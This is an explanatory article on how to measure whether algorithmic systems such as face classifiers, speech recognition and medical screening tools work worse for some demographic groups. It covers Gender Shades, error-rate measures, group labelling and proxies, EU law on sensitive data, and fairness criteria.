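# Quality-of-service disparities in algorithmic systems: how to measure whether a system works worse for some groups

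## What it means for a system to work worse for some groups

A quality-of-service disparity is a difference between groups of people in how well a system works for them. For example, dictation software may garble one group's speech more often than another's, a camera may fail to detect faces with darker skin, or a film service may give older viewers worse suggestions. A group here is a set of people who share one or more characteristics, such as sex, age band, skin type or first language. A disparity can be unintentional, and it can occur even when the system makes no decisions about people's lives. An auditor finds it by scoring the system separately for each group and comparing the scores. It is hard to choose what to score and which people to test, and to know when a difference is real.

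### How it differs from other harms

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source package that computes performance by group, distinguishes four kinds of harm. An allocation harm occurs when a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information, as in hiring, school admissions and lending. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds nothing, as in face recognition, document search and product recommendation. A search engine that completes a half-typed query with a stereotype causes a stereotyping harm. An erasure harm occurs when a system behaves as if a group or its works did not exist. For example, a search engine might omit Cahokia, the remains of a large Native American city, from results for historical sites near St. Louis.

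A bank's lending model may predict default equally well for two groups and still lead the bank to refuse one of them far more often, which is a disparity in allocation but not in quality of service. A voice assistant that misunderstands one group's commands works worse for that group, even though no one is refused a loan. Stereotyping and erasure concern what a system's output conveys about a group, and they can harm people who don't use the system.

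A system can both serve a group badly and withhold opportunities from it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 papers and frameworks, uses job-application videos as an example. Suppose an employer's software transcribes recorded answers and ranks the candidates on the transcripts. If it makes errors transcribing applicants with a certain accent, it serves them badly, and if they miss out on an interview because of those errors, it also withholds an opportunity. An auditor would need to measure both transcription errors by group and the share of each group that the employer invites to interview.

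Fairlearn defines unfairness by its effect on people, not by its cause or intent, and avoids the word "bias" for that reason. This definition suits measurement because an auditor can establish that a gap between groups exists long before knowing whether it comes from too few training examples, prejudice in the data, or both.

### Where the term came from

The older half of this vocabulary comes from the keynote that Kate Crawford, cofounder of the AI Now Institute, gave at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, as recorded in the institute's *The Trouble with Bias*. Crawford distinguished allocative from representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", in the words Gizmodo reported. A representational harm, by Packt Hub's account, occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group along lines such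 as race, class or gender. Allocative harms happen in discrete decisions that are easy to count, but representational harms affect attitudes slowly and are hard to track. Solon Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach used the same pair of terms in the title of a conference paper that year, when quality of service was not yet a separate category.

Shelby and colleagues credit the term "quality-of-service harm" to Bird and colleagues, who introduced Fairlearn. Microsoft, where Fairlearn began, made the idea company policy in its Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft (2022) dates the first, internal version of the standard to autumn 2019. The second version, which was released to the public, has three fairness goals. Goal F1, "Quality of service", calls for similar service across demographic groups wherever Microsoft could remedy a difference by building the system differently. Goal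 F2 covers the allocation of resources and opportunities in fields such as finance, employment and healthcare, and goal F3 covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups. For F2, a team compares the rates at which groups receive a resource or opportunity, whereas for F1 it compares how well the system performs for each group and may also set a minimum that every group must reach.

Performance figures don't capture how users experience failures. Shelby and colleagues list three harms. People lose some or all of the benefit of the service. They do extra work, such as changing how they speak until a voice system understands them. They also feel that they do not belong. One speaker in a study they cite said voice technology "doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak". The extra work can also distort measurements, because a speaker who has learned to flatten their accent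 will appear well served in the usage logs.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI systems' ethical qualities from 257 papers and assigned only 53 of them (6.7%) to quality-of-service harm. This probably undercounts the measures that could detect such harm, because when a measure could signal several harms, they classified it by the source paper's framing. A difference in error rates could therefore count as allocative harm in a paper about loans. Only five of the 53 measures covered the interaction between a user and the output, where extra work and alienation would appear.

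### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of such a gap, in commercial software that labels photographed faces as male or female. It began with the test sets that researchers were using for face analysis. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and in Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender and age, 86.2% did. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22.

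Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It holds official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for their high share of women in parliament and for the contrast in skin colour. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin type for each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker women made up 21.3% of the set, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%. The researchers based the sex labels on names, titles and appearance, and used only two values because the products offered no others.

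In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer-vision company with headquarters in China. These are the shares of each group that the classifiers mislabelled, in per cent:

| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
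| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, so a buyer who saw only those figures might have thought all three products fit for use. But two of the three misclassified about a third of darker women, on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker faces but made almost no errors on darker men, so splitting the results by skin type alone would have suggested a general problem with dark skin.

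Photograph quality could also explain the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits had comparable resolution and the most consistent pose and lighting, and where parliament had members of both skin groups. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's classifier making no errors on men or lighter women but mislabelling 23.8% of darker women. The check is sensible but weak, because the South African subset contains only about 27 lighter women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour by itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with facial geometry, or with ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the vendors' training data.

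The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did, and all three later released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the vendors had not achieved the improvement by making service worse for everyone else. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's gap fell from 34.4 to 16.7, which is still large.

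Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, two companies outside the original study, whose products mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. The contrast with the three vendors in the original study is consistent with the idea that public naming led those vendors to improve. It does not prove this, because there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so their own rate of improvement is unknown. The three vendors could also have rebuilt the benchmark from its published description and tuned their products to it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it was retiring features that infer gender, age and emotional state from faces. Face matching, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, is a different task, so a fix to gender labelling is little evidence of how well face matching works.

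### Four counts and the rates they give

An error rate lumps together mistakes of different kinds. A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and a table of the four counts is a confusion matrix. Take "woman" as the yes answer. Microsoft's 2017 results then come out as follows, with counts worked back from the published percentages and so accurate only to within a face or two:

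| Outcome | All faces | Darker | Lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, labelled woman (true positive) | 506 | 215 | 291 |
| Woman, labelled man (false negative) | 61 | 56 | 5 |
| Man, labelled woman (false positive) | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Man, labelled man (true negative) | 684 | 299 | 385 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true yes cases that the system catches: 215 of 271 darker women, or 79%, against 98% of lighter women. Other names for it are true positive rate and recall.
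- **Miss rate** (false negative rate) is one minus sensitivity: 21% against 2%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of true no cases that the system wrongly flags: 19 of 318 darker men, or 6%, against none of the lighter men.
- **Precision** (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged cases whose true answer is yes: 215 of 234 among darker faces, or 92%, against 100%.
- **Base rate** is the share of a group whose true answer is yes: 46% of the darker faces and 43% of the lighter ones.

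Readers who check these figures against the paper will find two labels swapped in Buolamwini and Gebru's results table. It labels sensitivity "PPV", the usual abbreviation for positive predictive value, and precision "TPR", the usual abbreviation for true positive rate.

Which error rate matters depends on how a mistake affects people. In a tool that screens photographs of skin lesions for cancer, a false negative means that a person with cancer is sent home, and a false positive means that a healthy person has a needless biopsy. Base rates matter too. Women are nearly half of both skin-tone groups in the parliamentary set because the researchers chose countries to achieve that balance, whereas cancer is rare and may be more common in one group than in another. If sensitivity and false positive rate are equal across groups, precision will be lower in the group where cancer is less common,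 because a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

Most systems that give yes-or-no answers compute a score and answer yes when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, and each additional true case caught may bring more false alarms in one group than in another. A confidence cutoff can also change the measured error rate, as happened after *Gender Shades*. IBM tested a new version of its classifier on a replica of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, counting only answers given with more than 99% confidence. The follow-up audit counted all answers and found an error rate of 17.0%.

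### Disaggregated evaluation and the steps of an audit

Computing a performance measure separately for each group, instead of once for everybody, is a disaggregated evaluation. The measure stays the same and only the set of cases changes, but every test case now needs a group label. The overall figure is an average of the group figures, weighted by each group's share of the test set:

overall error = (share of group 1 × error in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error in group 2) + …

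The overall figure therefore depends on who is in the test set as well as on the system. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 12.9% of darker faces and 0.7% of lighter ones, for an overall error of 6.3% on a test set split roughly evenly between the two. On a test set with the skin-type mix of IJB-A, the overall error would have been about 3.2%, or roughly half as high, even with the same error rate for each group.

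This computation is one step in an audit. Auditors first decide which failures matter and to whom, choose the groups, including combinations such as darker-skinned women, and obtain test cases with reliable correct answers and group labels. They choose a performance measure and a disparity measure, such as a difference or ratio, that summarises how much the groups differ, and they decide in advance how large a gap they will accept. They compute the results, usually with a fairness toolkit, and test whether chance could have produced the gap. Then they look for its cause, decide whether to repair, restrict or withdraw the system, and report any disparity that remains. The nine requirements under Microsoft's goal F1 follow much the same order, from identifying groups at risk to telling customers which groups the system may still serve badly. They don't include a test for chance, which is a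 serious omission when a group has only a few dozen cases.

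## Choosing the failures and the groups to measure, and labelling people by group

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* recommends starting an audit with the system's failures. The way a system fails suggests which groups to compare. A team that starts with the columns in its database will probably compare men with women and young people with old, and may never test the accents or skin types on which its system fails.

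### Which failures to count

For each kind of error, an auditor needs to know who it harms and how much. Often that person doesn't operate the system. Fairlearn distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use or operate a system, from indirect stakeholders, whom it could harm even if they are neither users nor customers. For instance, a payments company runs a fraud detector, but blocking an honest transfer harms the person who sent it. With the skin-lesion tool, a clinic runs the software, but both kinds of error harm the patient. A missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, so the test set needs enough patients with cancer in each group, however many healthy patients it has.

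Many systems can also fail by giving no result. A camera may find no face, a chatbot may refuse a question, or the lesion software may reject a photograph as too blurred. Test scripts often drop these cases because there is no answer to score. Suppose an auditor runs a face system on 1,000 photographs from each of two groups. The system finds no face in 20 photographs from the first group and 200 from the second, and makes errors on 5% of the rest in each group. If the auditor drops the undetected faces, both groups have an error rate of 5%. If the auditor counts them as failures, the system fails on 6.9% of the first group's photographs and 24% of the second's. IBM's retest after *Gender Shades* had a similar problem, because it left out the classifier's less confident answers.

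It is best to report both the combined failure rate and the share of cases with no result, because getting no result can be more or less harmful than getting a wrong one. A patient whose photograph the software rejects may see a dermatologist instead, which is much better than a wrong all-clear. Usage logs can also undercount the people a system fails, because those for whom it never worked tend to stop using it.

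The "correct" answers used to count errors need checking too. To count the qualified candidates whom a hiring tool rejects, an employer must decide who was qualified. Fairlearn notes that the employer may have to use a substitute, such as whether a candidate passed the first stage of screening. If that stage was harder for one group, the error rates will be wrong for that group.

### Which groups to compare

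Anti-discrimination law supplies one set of groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) lists the classes that two US lending laws protect. Both laws cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, and one or the other also covers characteristics such as disability, age and marital status. Neither list includes accent, first language or the phone a person owns, any of which may determine whether speech recognition works. For transcription software, Fairlearn suggests also comparing performance across regional dialects and between native and non-native speakers.

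An audit usually needs both protected categories and groups based on what may cause the failure. Protected categories show whether a failure falls on people whom the law covers, but they can be a poor guide to what causes it. People of one ethnic group can have very different skin types, so a lesion tool that fails on dark skin may show only a modest gap between ethnic groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray classifier in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. Its sensitivity to an enlarged heart was 0.48 for men and 0.46 for women, but 0.59 for X-rays taken from back to front and 0.46 for those taken from front to back. The front-to-back view magnifies the heart's outline, which makes enlargement harder to judge.

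Some characteristics, such as skin tone, are continuous, so an auditor has to divide them into bands. Fairlearn warns that the choice of bands can hide a problem. Suppose a system errs on 30% of people with the darkest skin type and 5% of everyone else. If the darkest type makes up a fifth of a "darker" band, the band's error rate is 10%.

Looking at one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem, as *Gender Shades* showed with darker-skinned women. But combining characteristics quickly produces many small groups. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations. A test set of 3,000 people, spread evenly, leaves 50 in each, and if one person in ten has the disease, the auditor must estimate sensitivity from five people. Real test sets are uneven, so some combinations will be empty. Adding six skin types makes 360 combinations. Even without skin type, an auditor who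 examines the groups formed by each characteristic alone and by each pair, as well as the 60 combinations, has 125 groups to compare, and the system will appear to work badly for some of them by chance.

A sensible approach is to choose a short list of combinations in advance, based on past audits or how the system fails, and collect extra test cases for them. The auditor can still search the other combinations for possible gaps, then check any apparent gap on new data.

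### Where group labels come from

Asking people is the best way to learn things that only they know, such as their ethnic identity, gender or first language. But many organisations can't ask, or don't get answers. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes two cases. US lenders may collect race and ethnicity from mortgage applicants but generally not from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health plans lack the data for most of their members, because it is expensive to collect and people fear discrimination if they reveal it. Lenders may invite applicants to identify themselves for compliance checks, as Chen and colleagues note, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

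To label skin tone in photographs, annotators can compare the skin with a chart. A dermatologist devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin burns and tans in sunlight. The ten-tone Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, is meant to represent a wider range of skin. Annotators see only the photograph, so poor lighting can make them record someone as darker than they are. Having several people label the same images independently at least shows how often they disagree. When annotators label gender or ethnicity, they record how a person looks to them. This can be useful for auditing software that also works from appearance, but it can't replace the person's own answer.

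The remaining option is a proxy, meaning something on record that predicts group membership. The best-known method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address:

1. Look up the surname in census data to find what share of people with that name belong to each racial group. Say 60% belong to group X and 40% to group Y.
2. Look up what share of each group's national population lives in the person's neighbourhood. Say 1 in 10,000 members of X live there, and 4 in 10,000 members of Y.
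3. Multiply the two figures for each group: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for X, and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Y.
4. Divide by the total, 2.2, so that the results add up to one. The person has a 27% chance of belonging to X and a 73% chance of belonging to Y.

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. To turn each person's probabilities into a group label, analysts commonly assign a group when its probability passes a cutoff, such as 80%, and drop anyone with no probability above it. An 80% cutoff would exclude the person in the example from the audit. Kallus and colleagues cite a case in which a US regulator used a BISG analysis to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

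A second classifier can also infer people's groups from images or text. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a fairness toolkit, does this when group labels are unavailable at the time of use, but it still needs true group labels in the validation data to set the system's thresholds.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

If label errors are random, they make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are equal in size, and a random 20% of people in each carry the other group's label. The auditor will observe:

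error in "A" = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

error in "B" = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

The true gap of 20 points looks like 12. With equal groups and a share *e* of labels swapped, the observed gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. An auditor who knows *e* can therefore recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by (1 − 2*e*), which here gives 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The gap shrinks more when one group is small. If B makes up a tenth of the test set, most people labelled "B" are really members of A, and the observed rates are 10.5% and 16.2%, a gap of less than 6 points.

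Errors in group labels are often correlated with the system's errors, which can make the measured gap too large or too small. For example, an underexposed photograph may lead an annotator to record darker skin and also cause the software to fail. This moves failures into the darker-skinned group and exaggerates the gap.

Proxies have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two neighbourhoods, which we can assume have 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. An analyst who knows only addresses and uses a 50% cutoff will label everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B. Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by probability instead, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. The first two rows below are their lending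 examples, and the third applies the same arithmetic to a speech system that errs on 10% of A and 30% of B wherever they live. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Case | True gap | Gap with cutoff | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender favours the richer neighbourhood, but favours B within each | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
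| Speech system makes more errors on B in both neighbourhoods | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Weighting gives the right answer in the first case because approval depends only on the neighbourhood. On real mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy, Chen and colleagues found that cutoffs generally overstated the racial gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff chosen, while weighting tended to understate it. The third case matters most for quality of service, because failures caused by accent or skin tone depend on the person rather than on where they live. A small gap measured with address-based labels is therefore weak evidence that a speech or vision system serves both groups equally well.

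Kallus and colleagues prove that no method can recover the true gap from proxies alone, except under unrealistically strong conditions. They call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious". An auditor can instead compute the smallest range that is certain to contain the true gap, given the data. In the speech example, the system makes 16 errors in the richer neighbourhood and 24 in the poorer, or 40 in all. The addresses are consistent with all 40 falling on the 100 members of A, or all 40 on the 100 members of B, so the gap could be anything from 40 points against A to 40 points against B. In the first lending example, everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same outcome, so the range shrinks to a single value, 40 points.

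Kallus and colleagues derive such ranges for several measures, including the gap in sensitivity, and show how to allow for sampling error. A better proxy or added assumptions narrow the range. An auditor can show that a disparity exists without knowing anyone's group if the range excludes zero, but needs better group labels if the range is wide.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or substantial public interest on the basis of a law with suitable safeguards. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Sex, age and first language are not on the list, so an auditor can use them under the ordinary rules for personal data.

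Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act was to provide such a basis for audits. It would have allowed providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. It never took effect. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted it a few days before it was due to apply and inserted a broader Article 4a. A provider may now use the data only where strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

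- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
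- The provider's records explain why the data were necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a extends the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. It applies only when they are looking for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A lesion tool should meet this test, but a film service that gives one ethnic group worse suggestions might not. The extension does not require anyone to audit. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

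Two of the conditions complicate audits. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. The deletion rule may force a company to collect labels again when it updates its system. The GDPR also continues to apply, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves it unaffected except by Article 4a and one other provision.

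The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR itself, but they are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that Parliament's position is likely in February 2027. The European Commission's original proposal includes an exception for special-category data in AI development. A Council document explains that the exception would cover only data that a company processes without aiming to. It would not help an auditor who sets out to collect data on ethnicity.

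### Whether to collect sensitive data

The argument for collecting group labels is that nobody can measure the gap without them, and proxies may give the wrong answer. Few developers publish the figures. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and age groups for fewer than 19%.

The argument against collecting data on people's ethnicity or health is that it can leak, and that an organisation can use it to discriminate. People who have experienced discrimination have the most reason to withhold the information, and they may also be the people whom the system serves worst. Collecting the data also doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problems it reveals. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint opinion on the draft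 of Article 4a. According to the National Law Review, they wanted the use of such data to remain strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to robust safeguards. According to Mondaq, they also wanted to restrict it to cases where the risk from bias was serious enough.

These objections apply more strongly to labelling every user than to labelling a test set. An audit needs perhaps a few thousand people. They can consent, be paid and give their own labels, and the organisation can store their data separately from its customer records. Volunteers may not be typical users, so the auditor should check that their photographs or recordings resemble those the system receives in practice. The auditor can also use this sample to measure how often a proxy is wrong and whether the proxy's errors are related to the system's.

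### Searching for badly served groups without labels

Another approach is to let an algorithm look for groups of cases on which a system performs badly. It needs no demographic labels, although measuring performance still requires the correct answer for each case. Bissoto and colleagues tested this in a study published in October 2026, using 223,228 chest X-rays and a classifier trained to detect an enlarged heart. The method works as follows:

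1. The classifier gives each image a score.
2. A separate model, CLIP, which learned from ordinary pictures and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance.
3. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar scores and similar descriptions. The researchers fitted it on one set of images and used it to sort the 22,281 images of the test set.
4. The researchers computed the classifier's performance in each cluster, and looked for recorded characteristics that were unusually common there.

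They obtained 15 groups of between 223 and 4,354 images, and compared them with 17 groups defined by recorded characteristics such as sex, age, race and X-ray view:

| Measure | Discovered groups | Groups from records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |

The wide range in sensitivity is less meaningful than it looks because the algorithm forms the groups using the classifier's own scores. If nearly all the images in a cluster score above the threshold, the classifier will flag nearly all of them, including nearly every true case. This happened in the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, where the classifier also wrongly flagged 98% of the healthy patients.

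Other groups were more informative. In one, where men with a high body mass index were common, the classifier detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist for review. Another group on which the classifier did badly contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the condition) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker annotations for only 200 test images, so chance could explain the rise.

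The researchers also added two artificial marks to the images, a vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images of diseased patients. The algorithm separated all four combinations of marks, which shows that it can find a strong hidden pattern, though real patterns are less clear-cut. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a model trained on biomedical images, the performance gaps were similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. Nothing in the records explained some of the groups, so a doctor would have to look through the images to find what they had in common.

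The method also cannot replace a comparison of demographic groups. Among the groups from records, Black patients had the largest disparity. The classifier wrongly flagged 11% of those with healthy hearts, compared with 6% of white patients. But none of the 15 groups the method discovered was significantly associated with being Black.

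## Choosing a performance measure and a disparity measure

An auditor has to choose a performance measure, such as accuracy, and a disparity measure, such as the difference or ratio between groups. The same test results can show a large gap under one pair of measures and no gap under another.

Suppose an auditor tests the skin-lesion tool on 1,000 people, 110 of whom have skin cancer. The figures are invented:

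| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged (true positive, TP) | 81 | 15 |
| Ill, cleared (false negative, FN) | 9 | 5 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positive, FP) | 81 | 5 |
| Healthy, cleared (true negative, TN) | 729 | 75 |
| Everyone | 900 | 100 |

The tool misses 10% of cancers in group A and 25% in group B. An auditor who compared only accuracy would report no disparity, because the tool is right about 90% of the people in each group.

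### Measures built from the four counts

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) ÷ everyone | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 6.25% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 50% | 75% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 18% | 20% |

**Accuracy** counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad, so it hides the gap here. Only nine of the 90 errors in A are missed cancers, compared with five of the ten in B. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that accuracy is also a poor guide when a condition is rare, because software that never finds a case can still score well. A program that cleared everybody would be 90% accurate in A, the same as the tool, and 80% accurate in B. It would seem to serve B worse,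 although it would find no cancers in either group.

**Sensitivity** does not account for false alarms. A tool that flagged everyone would score 100%, so an auditor should always report sensitivity with the false positive rate. In B, sensitivity is also calculated from only 20 people, so each person changes it by five percentage points. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a way to audit clinical risk models, likewise states that the effective sample size is the number of positive cases in the smaller group.

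**The false positive rate** and the sensitivity are both lower in B, which suggests that the tool needs stronger evidence before it flags someone in B. The lower false positive rate is therefore not clear evidence of better service. A low rate can also mean many false alarms if most people are healthy. In A, the tool wrongly flags only 10% of healthy people, but that is 81 people, the same as the number of cancers it finds.

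**Precision** matters to the doctor who has to act on a flag. By this measure the tool serves B much better than A, at 75% against 50%, but most of that gap comes from B's higher base rate. If the tool had the same sensitivity and false positive rate in B as in A, it would catch 18 of B's 20 cancers and wrongly flag 8 of its 80 healthy people, for a precision of 69%. The difference in base rates accounts for 19 of the 25 points, so precision is a misleading measure of service quality wherever base rates differ.

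### Measures for scores and other outputs

Many systems give a probability as well as a yes or no. A score is **calibrated** for a group if, of the people in it who get a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to be ill. This matters when someone uses the number itself, such as a doctor explaining a patient's risk. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The auditor sorts a group's cases into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share who are ill, and averages the gaps:

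calibration error = sum over bins of (share of the group in the bin) × |share ill − average score|

Suppose the lesion tool gives everyone it flags a score of 50% and everyone it clears a score of 1%. In A, 50% of the flagged and 1.2% of the cleared are ill, so the calibration error is only 0.2 percentage points. In B, the true shares are 75% and 6.25%, so the error is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5.25 = 9.2 points. A doctor who told a cleared patient in B that the risk of cancer was 1% would understate it about sixfold.

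Good calibration doesn't make a score useful. Software that gave every patient their group's cancer rate as a score, 10% in A and 20% in B, would be perfectly calibrated in both groups but wouldn't help identify which patients in either group had cancer. Measured calibration also depends on how the auditor bins the scores. *KAISEN* uses bins of equal width and then bins with equal numbers of cases, to see whether the results agree. It also reports the largest error in any one bin, because an average can hide a large error in one range of scores.

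**The area under the ROC curve** (AUC) measures how well the scores rank people. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a tool with only two scores the formula is simple:

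AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) ÷ 2

This gives 0.90 for A and 0.84 for B. Real gaps can be much larger. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 99,492 records of diabetes patients from US hospitals and found an AUC gap of 0.262 between subgroups, which the overall figure did not show.

AUC is useful before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a clinic will use only one. If a software fault halved every score in group B, the ranking within B would stay the same, and so would its AUC. But many ill people in B would fall below the threshold the clinic uses for everyone. An auditor who has compared AUCs therefore also needs to compare error rates at that threshold.

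**Average loss** is the most general measure. The auditor gives each case a penalty that depends on how wrong the output was, and averages the penalties within each group. For a predicted number the penalty might be the squared error, and word error rate does a similar job for transcripts. Penalties also allow an auditor to say that some mistakes are worse than others. If a missed cancer costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the average losses are:

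group A: (9 × 10 + 81 × 1) ÷ 900 = 0.19

group B: (5 × 10 + 5 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.55

B's average loss is almost three times A's. The weight of 10 for a missed cancer is open to dispute, but B does worse whenever a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm, and the groups are equal if the two count the same. Average loss also depends on base rates. Even with A's sensitivity and false positive rate, B would have a higher average loss than A, at 0.28, because more of its members have cancer.

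### Four criteria built on these measures

Researchers have turned several of these measures into formal criteria for fairness. The simplest, **demographic parity**, requires equal selection rates, meaning that the system gives a positive result to the same share of each group. US employment regulators' "four-fifths rule" also compares selection rates. Selection rate doesn't measure service quality, because it is calculated without the correct answers. If the lesion tool flagged 20 people in B at random, its selection rate for B would still be 20%, but it would catch only about four of the 20 cancers.

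*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises this objection and adds that demographic parity can rule out a perfect system. A perfect lesion tool would flag 10% of A and 20% of B, a gap of ten points. The actual tool's gap is only two points, so demographic parity would rank it above the perfect one. Selection rates can still be worth comparing where a system distributes something valuable, particularly if the recorded "correct" answers may be wrong. The tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* gives the example of past hiring decisions that reflect social bias.

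Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do use the correct answers. **Equalized odds** requires that people with the same true answer have the same chance of a yes, whatever their group:

P(flagged | ill, A) = P(flagged | ill, B)

P(flagged | healthy, A) = P(flagged | healthy, B)

Sensitivity and the false positive rate must both be equal across groups. Auditors usually measure how far a system falls short by taking the larger of the two gaps. For the lesion tool, the gaps are 15 points and 3.75 points, so the "equalized odds difference" is 15 points. Readers can't tell from this number alone which kind of error is responsible or which group is worse off. A tool with a false positive rate 15 points higher in group A could have the same score.

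**Equal opportunity** drops the condition on healthy people and requires only equal sensitivity. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where a yes is good for the person, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. It also suits the lesion tool, because a person with cancer benefits from being flagged. A fraud detector's false alarms block honest payments, so the auditor should compare false positive rates there instead.

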